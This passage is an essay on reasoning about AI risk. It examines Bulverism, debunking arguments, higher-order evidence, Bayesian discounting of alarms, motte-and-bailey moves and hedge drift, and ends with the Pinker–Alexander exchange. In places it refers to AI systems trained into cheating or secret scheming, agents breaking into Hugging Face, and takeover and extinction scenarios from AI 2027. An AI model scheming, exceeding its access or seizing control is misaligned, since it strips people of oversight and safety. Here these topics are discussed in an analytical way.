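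One reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* found the trauma hypothesis "too much like Bulverism", which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why they hold the belief. Valentine denied assuming that people who disagreed were wrong, and hoped to name signs that would show whether the hypothesis was right. Another reader pointed out that people outside LessWrong also predict catastrophe, and asked how LessWrong's adoption of their argument could make it wrong.

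The charge is only partly fair. Valentine thought the danger was probably "exaggerated but not fabricated", and that there was only a small chance that it was all psychological projection. But Valentine also admitted that this view didn't come from finding faults in the arguments. Someone who explains why other people exaggerate a risk, without saying where their estimates go wrong, hasn't shown that they made a mistake.

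Lewis supported his rule with the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. You might suspect wishful thinking, but you can only find out by checking the sum, not by studying his psychology. This is good advice when you have the figures. But if the man has lost his papers and wants to borrow money on his word, it matters a great deal whether he tends to think he is rich regardless of what he has.

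Anyone can check a written argument about AI, so Lewis's rule applies to it fully. But much of what people know about the risk is testimony, such as an expert's estimate that the chance of a takeover is 15 per cent. Nobody can redo all the thinking behind that number, so a listener has to consider how reliable the expert is, and the expert's motives and feelings are relevant to that.

### The debunking argument

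A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy by aiming at a more modest conclusion, that a belief is unjustified. Kahane's version has a premise about the cause of the belief and a premise about whether that cause tracks the truth. A set of teaching notes, SIUE's *Debunking Arguments*, adds the principle that links them to the conclusion. Applied to alarm about AI, the argument runs as follows:

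1. People believe that AI will cause a catastrophe because the belief meets a need, such as the need for company.
2. That need has no connection with whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. A belief is unjustified if it comes from something that has no connection with its truth.

If all three are right, the belief is unjustified. The same argument would work against people who believe AI will not cause a catastrophe, if their belief protects their pride or their income. Kahane points out that debunkers can sometimes undermine both sides of a dispute in this way. Both sides would then be unjustified, although one would still be right.

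Jong and Visala's *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* describes arguments that start from the causes of religious belief and conclude that it is unjustified, false or both. The premises above can't show that a belief in a catastrophic risk is false, because they don't mention anything that would make the catastrophe less likely.

### Whether the need produced the belief

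To debunk a belief by tracing it to an emotional need, a critic has to show that the need explains the belief so completely that good reasoning played no part. Showing that the need contributed isn't enough. In Kahane's example, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and then he wouldn't have come to believe the theory of relativity. His musical shortcomings help explain his belief, but they cast no doubt on relativity.

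A lonely student might go to an AI safety meeting to find company, hear Christiano's argument about training, and accept it after checking it carefully. Loneliness would explain why the student heard the argument, but not why they accepted it. Someone can also start to believe something because of an emotional need and later find good reasons for it. If Marx got the idea of alienation from his illness and later found good evidence for it, the illness would no longer matter. But if the illness also made him mistake weak evidence for good evidence, he would only have been rationalising.

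We could tell whether a person has good reasons for a belief or is rationalising by watching how they respond when one of the reasons fails but the emotional need for the belief remains. The forecaster who was happy to move the expected date in *AI 2027* back by a year behaved like someone who had good reasons for the forecast.

For most people who have studied AI risk, an emotional need probably doesn't explain their whole belief. Such a need much more plausibly makes some of them more confident than they would otherwise be, but this supports only the weaker conclusion that their confidence is too high by some unknown amount.

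The causes of one person's belief can also differ from the causes of its popularity. A reader asked Valentine to imagine that people who had never heard of LessWrong wrote *AI 2027*. In that case, trauma among LessWrong members couldn't explain why anyone made the forecast, though it might explain why the members spread it. Valentine was mainly worried about the forecast's spread.

Kahane mentions a similar effect in philosophy. Most philosophers think that Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that could give people any pleasant experience they wanted, disproves the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but as the philosopher Tim Mulgan observed, few of them become philosophers. In the same way, people who find the case for AI catastrophe weak rarely apply for jobs in AI safety, and some people who find it strong refuse to help build AI.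 Agreement among people who work in AI safety, or among people who build AI, is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number who agree, even if they all reasoned well.

### Whether the need is unconnected with the truth

Kahane describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Her admiration doesn't depend on his conduct, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about how he behaved.

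Distress from infancy, loneliness and pride in one's career would be like the mother's love, because a person would have them whether or not anyone had built dangerous AI. Fear is harder to classify, because some people's fear would have eased if the facts had been different. The debunking argument doesn't apply to that fear, although the fear may still be out of proportion.

Even a selfish need can lead people towards the truth. A mathematician who wants admiration from colleagues who check every proof has a strong motive to publish correct ones. Valentine acknowledged that LessWrong members care about getting things right, which limits how far a frightening idea can spread there on fear alone, at least when members can check it.

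### Whether such a belief is unjustified

Philosophers have found problems with the seemingly obvious principle that a belief is unjustified if its cause has no connection with its truth. Roger White's *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) questions whether the cause of a belief is a special reason for doubt. One of White's examples comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, and that he would probably have done the same if he had gone there.

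White thought that if Cohen had something to worry about, it was mainly that equally able people had considered the same arguments and disagreed with him. Cohen could have known that without knowing why he held his own view. Similarly, someone alarmed about AI doesn't need a theory about trauma to have a reason for doubt, because LeCun, an eminent expert, is not alarmed. LeCun has the same reason for doubt, because Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, is very worried.

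Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) gives causes a larger role. Vavova argues that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To tell whether a reason is independent, they have to set aside the belief and their arguments for it, and ask whether the information about its cause still suggests that they are mistaken.

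Suppose a football supporter learns that he follows the sport only because his father did. This gives him no reason to doubt his judgement about whether a particular goal was offside. But suppose he learns that he has judged 80 per cent of close offside decisions in his own team's favour, while video replays favoured each team about equally often. He then has good reason to doubt his next judgement. Both facts are about irrelevant influences on him, but only the mismatch with the replays is evidence of error.

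Debunkers often argue only that we have no independent reason to trust a belief, which is weaker than giving a reason to think it wrong. For example, Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* describes an argument that evolution shaped our values, and that we have no reason to think it would have shaped them to match the truth about what is valuable. If we gave up every belief we couldn't support independently, we would have very few left. We couldn't even rely on memory, since we can't check whether our memories have been accurate without using memory.

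The philosophy blog Philosophy Etc (2015) argues that the debunkers' principle undermines itself. Reasonable people can deny the principle, and its truth makes no difference to what happens in the world, so we have no independent grounds for thinking that anyone's belief in it tracks the truth. Anyone who accepts the principle should therefore stop believing it. This is a good objection to a debunker who demands independent support for every belief, but it doesn't affect Vavova's narrower rule, which applies only when there is evidence of error.

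Under Vavova's rule, the experiments on motivated reasoning and emotion matter to both sides of the AI dispute because they are evidence that wishes and fears lead people into error. None of them was about AI, and most of the effects were modest. If someone knows they have a strong wish or fear about AI, the experiments justify holding their belief with moderately less confidence, but not giving it up.

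Kahane thinks that debunking is most effective when people run out of reasons and rely on intuition. Alarmed people can give reasons for thinking that training can produce AI systems that cheat, but they have much less to say about why the chance of a takeover is 30 per cent rather than 3. Calm people have just as little to say about why it is 1 per cent rather than 10, so the estimates on both sides are easier to debunk than the arguments.

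### Evidence that a reasoner may be impaired

Philosophers use "higher-order evidence" to mean evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, as opposed to evidence about the matter itself. David Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a participant in an experiment on a drug that makes most people very bad at simple logic puzzles without their noticing. The participant reads that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they put the drug in the participant's coffee.

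Christensen argues that the participant should become much less confident, even though the reasoning was perfect and the news had nothing to do with bulls. Suppose, for illustration, that people choose between four answers, that sober people are right 95 per cent of the time, and that drugged people do no better than guessing, so they are right 25 per cent of the time. The participant's confidence should fall from 95 to 60 per cent if there is a 50 per cent chance that the coffee contained the drug, and to 25 per cent if it certainly did. In the second case, the participant would be no better off than someone who hadn't tried the puzzle, but would have no special reason to think that Ferdinand is a bull.

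Some philosophers disagree and think that people who have reasoned correctly remain justified whatever they learn about having been drugged, because the facts about Ferdinand still support the conclusion. But the participant can't tell whether the reasoning was correct. Going over the puzzle again would not help much, since a drugged person would find a bad answer just as convincing the second time. Asking someone who hadn't drunk the coffee would be better.

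People who are very frightened of AI, or very attached to the idea that it is safe, are in a milder version of this situation. They may have reasoned well, but if they have good evidence that their feelings distort their judgement, rereading their favourite argument and still finding it convincing shouldn't reassure them.

### Doom or terror

Valentine made a similar point about terror, but took it too far. One reader had argued that the case for AI danger had grown stronger. The reader's reasons were that leading researchers had signed a letter about the risk of extinction, which suggested that the idea persuaded more than just amateurs, and that there were now many concrete examples of newer models misbehaving.

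Valentine thought this was a logical error and described two possible worlds. In one, AI really is about to destroy us. In the other, people are terrified without realising it, see their terror in the world around them, and agree with each other because they are all doing this. The case for doom would seem compelling in both worlds, so Valentine held that "precious few, if any" arguments for doom could show which world we were in, however sound they were.

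Another reader replied that what we want to know in the end is whether catastrophe is coming soon. Terror is a confounder, meaning something that can distort the evidence, and it can be present or absent in either case. This gives four combinations:

| | Catastrophe is coming soon | Catastrophe is not coming soon |
|---|---|---|
| **Terror drives much of the alarm** | Frightened people are warning of a real danger, and may describe it badly | Frightened people are warning of a danger that comes mostly from their own minds |
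| **Terror does not drive the alarm** | People have reasoned their way to a correct warning | People have made an honest mistake, or warned sensibly about something that was possible but didn't happen |

The reader was right that Valentine's two worlds leave out frightened people who are warning of a real danger and calm people who are honestly mistaken. Valentine later gave an example of terror combined with real danger, a person having a panic attack in a burning building. If we discovered that terror drives most of the alarm about AI, we still wouldn't know whether the danger is real.

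Valentine also conflated how compelling an argument seems with whether it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. How compelling an argument seems to terrified people may be worthless as evidence, for the same reason that Christensen's participant can't rely on going over the puzzle again. But if someone has a sound argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, then AI will cause one, however terrified that person is.

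We still have to find out whether an argument is sound, but people who aren't terrified can help. Some of Valentine's readers expected catastrophe but felt no terror, and they can check the reasoning, as can people who think the risk is small. Some of the evidence, such as OpenAI's agents getting into Hugging Face, also doesn't depend on what LessWrong members feel or what they went through as infants.

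The reader who had mentioned the letter added that good arguments would still be of some use if terror had a strong but not overwhelming effect on people's judgement. Valentine replied that evidence of danger doesn't show how much of the alarm has spread because of terror. This is true, but it is about why people believe in the danger, and the other reader had asked about the danger itself.

Valentine's better reply was that we can't study the problem from outside, because terror may be distorting the study too. On this view, people who can't tell what is real should correct their perception before doing anything else. Valentine admitted to putting this in black-and-white terms to make the logic clear, and the advice depends on the distortion being extreme. A person whose judgement is only somewhat distorted can work on the distortion and the danger at the same time. For example, someone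 starting to panic in a burning building should take a breath and also look for the exit.

The same analogy also supports Valentine's concern that exaggeration affects what people decide to do about AI. Panic can make people choose the wrong door even when the fire is real. Similarly, a community could be right about the danger of AI but respond badly because it was frightened.

Covid is a useful comparison because we know how it turned out. One reader recalled that, early in the pandemic, people said to stop making a big deal of it because many earlier scares had come to nothing. The reader agreed that there was no reason to panic, but thought it had been right to take reasonable precautions. The important question was whether the virus was dangerous, and the reader thought the same question mattered for AI.

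In another comment on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a reader who thought extinction unlikely suggested that feeling we are all about to die has little to do with whether we are. The reader concluded that if feelings are a poor guide to danger, people will sometimes feel safe when they aren't, which people who mistrust alarm often miss.

### How much to discount an alarm

A listener who suspects that some people would raise the alarm whatever the facts can calculate how much less to trust them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the listener at first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a well-informed person would raise the alarm with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so when such a person raises the alarm, the odds become 3 to 9 and the chance rises to 25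 per cent.

Now suppose that half of the people who might raise the alarm have an emotional need to, and would do so with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the danger is real. The listener can't tell who they are. The chance of hearing an alarm is still 0.9 if the danger is real, but if it isn't, the chance is now 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and an alarm raises the listener's estimate only from 10 to 14 per cent.

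The figure of 14 is much closer to 10 than to 25 because people with the emotional need raise more alarms than the others, especially when there is no danger. In this example they make up half of the people but raise about 71 per cent of the alarms.

If everyone who might raise the alarm had the need, an alarm would be equally likely with or without the danger. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the chance of danger would stay at 10 per cent.

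The same method works for reassurance. Suppose a well-informed person would have a 90% chance of saying there was nothing to worry about if the danger were not real, and a 30% chance if it were. Some people, perhaps because their careers depend on it, would have a 90% chance of saying so in either case.

| How many would say it whatever the facts | Chance of danger after hearing an alarm | Chance of danger after hearing reassurance |
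|---|---|---|
| None of them | 25% | 4% |
| Half of them | 14% | 7% |
| All of them | 10% | 10% |

Mistrusting an alarm lowers the estimate and mistrusting reassurance raises it, but neither can move it past 10 per cent. A listener who decides that all the alarmed people are driven by terror, and concludes that there is no danger, has treated worthless testimony as good evidence of safety.

An alarm is evidence of safety only if people raise it more often when there is no danger than when there is. Jong and Visala consider arguments of this kind against religion, which claim that whatever produces the belief tends to produce false beliefs. It is hard to see why fear of AI would work like that. It might if alarm led people to take precautions that prevented the catastrophe, but that would be a poor reason to ignore the alarm.

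Several discounted alarms can still add up. If three people raise the alarm independently, each with a ratio of 1.5, the listener's estimate should rise from 10 to 27 per cent, slightly more than after one fully trusted alarm. But if the second and third people are only repeating the first, the listener should count one alarm. Valentine suspected that people on LessWrong were amplifying each other's fears. If so, the number of people there who are afraid matters less than it seems to. The same applies to AI developers who reassure each other at work.

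The discount applies only to testimony. If an alarmed person also gives an argument, or reports an experiment that others can repeat, the listener should judge that separately, and may end up well above or below 10 per cent. People who discount an expert's opinion because of the expert's motives sometimes fall back into Bulverism by dismissing the expert's data as well.

The starting figure of 10 per cent may also need adjusting, depending on where the listener got it. If it came partly from trusting the same alarmed people, then discounting their testimony should lower it too, perhaps to 5 per cent. If it came from people who had reasons to be reassuring, discounting their testimony should raise it. The reader who called terror a confounder noted that many people put the chance of catastrophe within ten years between 5 and 20 per cent, and thought that allowing for terror would not change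 such estimates enough to matter much for what anyone should do.

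## Motte-and-bailey: how a valid concern can protect a weaker claim

A person can make a good argument for one claim and then treat it as support for a much stronger one. Someone might argue well that AI agents will cause serious accidents, and then talk as though they had shown that AI will kill everyone. When a listener objects, they defend the point about accidents. The listener can't fault that point and drops the objection. In the next conversation, the speaker again claims that AI will kill everyone, though nobody has tested that claim.

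The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after a type of medieval castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The bailey was land where people wanted to live, but only a ditch or a fence protected it. The motte was a mound topped by a tower, dark and unpleasant but easy to defend. People retreated there during an attack and returned to the bailey afterwards. Shackel thought some postmodernist writers did the same with their claims, making exciting statements about truth and knowledge but defending only dull ones when challenged.

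A shop owner might put up a sign promising that a herbal tea cures colds (the bailey). When a customer asks for evidence, the owner answers that a hot drink soothes a sore throat (the motte), which nobody disputes. The customer leaves without any evidence that the tea cures colds, and the sign stays up.

In a 2014 blog post, Shackel corrected people who called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. A fallacy is a fault in a single argument, but Shackel was describing a doctrine, meaning a set of claims that includes an attractive one that is hard to defend and a dull one that is easy to defend. The distinction matters when several people share the doctrine. Suppose the owner of a tea shop describes a tea only as a hot drink, while an assistant talks only about what it cures. Neither has committed a fallacy, but both are promoting the same tea, and a customer can fairly complain that the owner's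 modest claim protects the assistant's bold one.

### Patterns that look similar

Equivocation is using one word in two senses within an argument. The owner would be equivocating if they said that the tea is a treatment for colds, that a treatment makes an illness go away, and that the tea therefore makes colds go away. "Treatment" first means anything people take for a cold, and then something that works. A customer can expose this by asking what the word means. In a motte-and-bailey, each statement may be clear, and the customer can see the problem only by comparing what the owner says at different times.

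An honest retreat also starts with the owner admitting that they can defend only the point about hot drinks, but then the owner takes down the sign. Customers can't tell during the conversation whether a retreat is honest, so they have to come back the next day and check whether the sign is still in the window.

The owner could also make both claims openly, saying that hot drinks soothe a sore throat and that they believe this tea shortens colds, though they have only their own experience to go on. The belief may well be false, but the customer knows what the owner is claiming and how little evidence supports it.

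To show that someone is using a motte-and-bailey, a critic needs evidence that the person made a bold claim, defended only a more modest one when challenged, and later relied on the bold claim again without new support. Many accusations in the AI dispute include only part of this evidence.

Philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman describe a larger family of such moves in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011). An immunising strategy is an argument brought in from outside a belief system to protect it from criticism and evidence. A defence mechanism protects the system from within. For example, psychoanalysts could treat a critic's rejection of their theory as "resistance", which the theory itself predicts. One type they describe is a moving target, where believers change what a claim means when someone attacks it. A motte-and-bailey similarly diverts people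 who try to test the bold claim, though the claim remains falsifiable, since someone could still test the tea.

People can use a motte-and-bailey on themselves. A worried person may ask whether AI is dangerous, correctly decide that it is, and feel that they have confirmed a much more pessimistic belief. In this way, a wish or a fear can change which question people ask before they consider the evidence.

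### From "AI could be dangerous" to "AI will probably destroy us"

One critic of AI doom distinguished two claims that people tend to conflate. The modest claim is that advanced AI could be dangerous. The critic accepted this claim, which needs little evidence because we could say the same about contact with aliens or large-scale human cloning. The bold claim is that catastrophe is likely, which needs much more support. Many people who make the bold claim cite technical arguments for it, such as the argument that training tends to produce AI systems that secretly scheme. The critic thought that if their belief doesn't depend on those arguments, it is a mistake to debate the arguments as though they were the source of the disagreement.

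Another participant thought "technical" was a distraction. If someone warns you of a flood, you want to know where the water is coming from and how the land lies, and you may not care how much they know about hydrodynamics. This is a fair defence of people who believe the bold claim for ordinary reasons. But they still have to explain why a flood is likely, and "rivers sometimes flood" supports only the motte.

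People can also switch from one feared outcome to another. One essayist counted seven outcomes that people call doom, including a world where machines do everything better and people feel useless, a shrinking population as machines replace workers and soldiers, and a war where a new machine species wipes us out. The essayist suspected that when people stop believing in one of these, they often move their anxiety to another, so debates rarely change their minds.

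That suspicion needs care, because someone can reasonably fear several things at once. If a person gives each of seven separate outcomes a 2 per cent chance, the total is 14 per cent, and fully refuting one still leaves 12. They aren't sliding between claims if they remain worried, but they may be if refutations never lower the total.

The essayist used to say privately that the chance of doom was about 12 per cent, but stopped giving a number in public because people treated it as a commitment to ban AI research. The essayist pointed out that someone in 1900 might have put the chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect at 20 per cent without wanting to ban every machine that burned coal.

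In *Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong writer describes people who worry about extinction but frame their arguments around "existential risk", which also covers disempowerment, where people survive but AI systems control the future. The broader claim is easier to defend, but some listeners think disempowerment would be tolerable or even pleasant, so they haven't agreed to what the speaker thinks they have. The writer also warns against treating the whole concern as answered once someone shows that extinction is unlikely, because many of Yudkowsky's arguments about extinction would still support disempowerment if AI systems cared just enough about people to keep them alive.

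### A ladder of claims

We can see how much the modest claim supports the bold one by arranging them as steps, each adding something to the one before. The numbers below are invented.

| Claim | Chance, if the previous claim is true | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI does serious harm, for example through a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people | 90% (nothing comes before it) | 90% |
| People also lose control of AI | 50% | 45% |
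| Humanity also dies out as a result | 30% | 13.5% |

The last figure comes from multiplying the three chances:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135

Suppose a campaigner spends an hour presenting evidence of serious harm, and raises the first figure from 90 to 99 per cent. The estimated chance of extinction rises from 13.5 to about 14.9 per cent. Even proof of serious harm would raise it only to 15. But if the campaigner calls all three claims "AI risk", the audience may leave feeling almost certain about extinction because they feel almost certain about serious harm. To raise the estimate for extinction much further, the campaigner would need evidence about the later steps. For instance, doubling the 30 per cent to 60 would double the original estimate from 13.5 to 27 per cent.

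Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by treating doubts about the last claim as doubts about the earlier ones. Suppose a sceptic shows that people would nearly always survive a loss of control, which cuts the chance of extinction in that case from 30 per cent to 3. The overall chance of extinction falls to about 1.4 per cent, but the chance of losing control is still 45 per cent and the chance of serious harm is still 90 per cent.

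A single event can bear on more than one step. The Hugging Face hack may be evidence about both control and harm, but anyone who uses it for both has to explain how it supports each.

The psychologist Steven Pinker criticised this way of reasoning in remarks that the blog Marginal Revolution published as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people who fear AI of building long chains out of "one dubious assumption after another". Each added assumption does lower the total, but multiplying along one chain can make it too low, because there may be other routes to the same outcome. If people kept control of AI, someone might still use it to design a disease that killed everyone. Giving that a 2 per cent chance after serious harm would add 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.9 percentage points, bringing the total to 14.4 per cent.

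Surveys can combine steps too. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who put extinction at 1 per cent and disempowerment at 9 would give the same answer as one who reversed those figures. Alexander quotes the wording in full, but someone repeating the result might say that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the next person to repeat it might leave out the 10 per cent.

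### When many people share a claim

Stefan Schubert uses the term "hedge drift" for what happens when a carefully qualified claim gradually loses its qualifications as other people repeat it. His main example is research in fields such as psychology and economics, where journalists and even other scientists often repeat findings without their caveats.

A claim can lose its qualifications as people repeat it, even if nobody is dishonest. If each person who repeats a claim has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a given qualification, that qualification has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five retellings. A claim that starts with three qualifications would keep all of them about 4 per cent of the time, if people drop them independently.

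Some people may want hedge drift to happen, however. They can make only the defensible claim and let others spread the exciting one. This is safer than switching between the two, because their own statements stay consistent. Schubert argued that even people who don't want hedge drift should expect it, and should act against it when a simple step would help. That seems right, although a writer can't correct every exaggeration of a claim.

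*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, applies Schubert's idea to people who warn about AI. Its writer shares their alarm but thinks many of them aren't remotely careful most of the time, and even the careful ones have days when they are rushed or upset. Also, when a movement is growing, outsiders mostly hear from newcomers. The writer had seen this in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Its leaders mostly recommended a healthy balance between helping others and having a life, but newcomers who hadn't found that balance posted, for example, that living on more than $20,000 a year is basically murder.

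Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised a related objection to the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Ball thought the statement was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly on the technology. There was no consensus for such a monopoly, so he accused the statement's supporters of creating "a false appearance of consensus".

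On Shackel's account of doctrines, a supporter who wants a global monopoly and later cites the signatures as evidence that thousands of people want one would be using the statement as a motte. A signatory who wants only what is in the statement has done nothing wrong. The signatures are evidence of support for the ban, and anyone who wants to claim support for a monopoly needs to collect signatures for that. Ball's worry may still be a good political reason not to sign, but it isn't a reason to think that building superintelligence would be safe.

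The LessWrong writer thought Ball's concern was reasonable and had no complete solution, but openly stating the bolder goal helps. The writer credited Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute with doing this fairly consistently, even about something as unpopular as being willing to go to war over illegal data centres. The writer also wanted people to keep seeking agreement on simple statements while watching for misuse. People who agree with a statement but distrust the politics around it should, in the writer's view, allow some slack, though "not infinite slack".

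People with smaller claims can also borrow authority from people with bolder ones. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, people who feared extinction first called their cause "AI safety". Groups with lesser concerns then adopted the name, partly to share the intellectual authority the extinction camp had built. The extinction camp moved to "AI alignment", lost that name in the same way, and ended up with an ugly but hard to misunderstand name, Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism".

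### The emotional version

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine described an "emotional analogue" of the motte-and-bailey. It happens in conversation, roughly like this:

1. A person talks about a real problem, such as the risk from AI, and has sound reasons to worry about it.
2. They also feel more dread than those reasons account for.
3. A friend mentions the dread.
4. The person takes this as a suggestion that the problem is less serious, which feels like the opposite of help.
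5. They answer that the problem is real, and they are right.
6. They conclude that their dread isn't just a personal matter, which is also right, but from then on they behave as though it were mostly not a personal matter.
7. Nobody looks at the dread, and the next conversation starts from the same sense of how bad things are.

The error is in step 6. If a third of someone's alarm came from the evidence and two thirds from old distress, they could truthfully say that their alarm wasn't just distress, but they would still be three times as alarmed as the evidence alone would make them.

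Shackel's pattern involves two claims, but here the person may never state the bold one, that things are as dire as they feel, and may not know they are defending it. A critic therefore can't simply quote them, as one could quote the shop owner's sign. The best evidence would be that the person will discuss any fact about AI for hours but changes the subject whenever someone asks how they are.

Saying that the problem is real can also be a fair answer. If the friend brought up the dread instead of answering an argument, that was Bulverism, and the person is right to return to the argument. The reply dodges the question only if the friend was asking about the person rather than about AI.

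The friend can use a motte-and-bailey as well. The modest claim is that feelings may affect how someone sees a danger, which is true of nearly everyone. The much bolder claim is that the danger is smaller than it looks, or that people should sort out their feelings before they work on AI. Valentine's post contains versions of both. Its bold claim is that if the 2028 review found rising alarm but no actual doom, emotional work might matter far more than AI strategy, because the danger was "probably not as dire as it always seems". Valentine stated both claims, along with a condition and a date, so readers could see the limits of each. Someone who quoted only the bold claim, then retreated when challenged to the point that everyone has feelings, would be using a motte-and-bailey.

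A calm person can have the same conversation in reverse. A man leaves the room whenever the news turns to AI, and his sister asks whether it frightens him. He replies that people have been predicting the end of the world for centuries and have always been wrong, which is true but doesn't answer her question.

### The same move among sceptics

The sceptic's motte is that nobody has proved that AI will destroy us. This is easy to defend, since Christiano and most others who warn about AI also say the outcome is uncertain. The bailey is that there is nothing to worry about. The motte doesn't support the bailey, because a disaster that nobody has proved will happen could still have any probability between zero and one.

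In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk asked Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, about existential risk. Kaplan said he couldn't categorically rule it out, but compared it to aliens landing tomorrow, which people don't worry about because it seems unlikely. Soon afterwards he called it "a made-up risk" that existed mainly because of science fiction. These claims differ because an unlikely risk might still deserve precautions, while a made-up one deserves none. The comparison also gives no reason to think the two chances are similar, since companies are spending billions of dollars to build AI and no similar effort makes an alien landing more likely. Still, nobody pushed Kaplan from one claim to the other, so he was jumping to a stronger claim more than retreating to a weaker one.

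*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a 2026 Korea Times editorial, is a closer call. It argued that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus" and that recent incidents called for prudence rather than panic. A lack of consensus that extinction is likely doesn't make it unlikely, because experts haven't agreed that AI is safe either. But the editorial also called for outside audits, confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clearer liability and more money for safety research, even on unlikely risks. A sceptic using the lack of consensus to dismiss the risk would have no reason to ask for these measures.

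Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is a clearer example of holding two claims openly. It rejects numerical estimates of doom and finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition. It also says that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and that governments and developers need to deal with this. LeCun doesn't use a motte-and-bailey either, because he states the bold claim himself.

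*Levels of Doom* also describes people who want superintelligence for its own sake and accept some risk of extinction to get it. In public they may talk about abundance and stability, which almost everyone wants. An opponent who argues that AI might not bring abundance is then not addressing their main reason.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, and each then wrote at length about the other's views. Both distinguished sensible concern from something stronger, so their exchange is a good test of the definition.

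Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, wrote that most "doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example is a machine that, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns human bodies into paperclips. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents as dangers he does take seriously. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

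Pinker had been more dismissive in *Enlightenment Now*, the 2018 book that *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* criticises. In it, he called fears of existential risk from AI a "21st-century version of the Y2K bug". This comparison has its own motte and bailey, because the millennium bug was both a scare that came to nothing and a real fault that programmers spent years fixing.

By 2026, according to IT之家, Pinker had admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. A retreat is honest when the person says they were wrong and what they were wrong about. Pinker didn't retreat on extinction but, judging by the letter, he was stating two claims openly.

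Pinker's argument has a weakness that is easily mistaken for a motte-and-bailey. Showing that the paperclip machine is absurd doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. Christiano's argument about training, for example, doesn't depend on a machine with a single mad goal. Pinker also says "most," so he hasn't ruled out every scenario, and how worried to be should depend on the ones that remain. One item on his list, unconstrained agents, is close to the second step of the ladder.

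Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026) opens with the end of *AI 2027*, co-written by Alexander, where an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and drones kill the survivors. Pinker says the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", and fairly adds that their median dates were later. But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of very powerful AI, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. His wording attaches the earlier date to the killing, which makes the forecast look closer to failing than it was. The story's details are also a poor target for criticism, because extinction in general is more likely than extinction by one particular sequence of weapons and drones.

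Alexander states his bold claim in numbers. Pinker cites him as putting the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker replies that such figures are "moods with decimal points", a line that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. That may be true, but if so, it may also be true of calling the risk "preposterous". A number at least keeps people from mistaking "likely" for "possible".

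*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander's reply to Pinker's letter, begins with Pinker's objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually surpass people. He also cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores.

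Alexander then speculated that one law might relate the intelligence of animals, through their neurons, to that of AI systems. He said Pinker didn't need to accept this, only the "drop-dead obvious fact" that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2. His argument didn't rest on the speculation, so a reader can reject the speculation and keep the rest, even though the move looks like a retreat to the motte.

The argument about GPT-6 answers Pinker's point about intelligence well, but it doesn't address what a more intelligent system would do to us. Alexander needs separate arguments for that. A reader who goes straight from agreeing that the models are improving to accepting a one in four chance of extinction has accepted several claims in between without examining them.

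In a satirical letter written as Ayn Rand, Robbins concluded that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This understates their differences over policy, since IT之家 reports that Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down. But if both accept that AI is dangerous, proving it again doesn't help either man's case. They still have to settle how likely extinction is and how much society should give up to reduce that risk.

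### When the accusation is unfair

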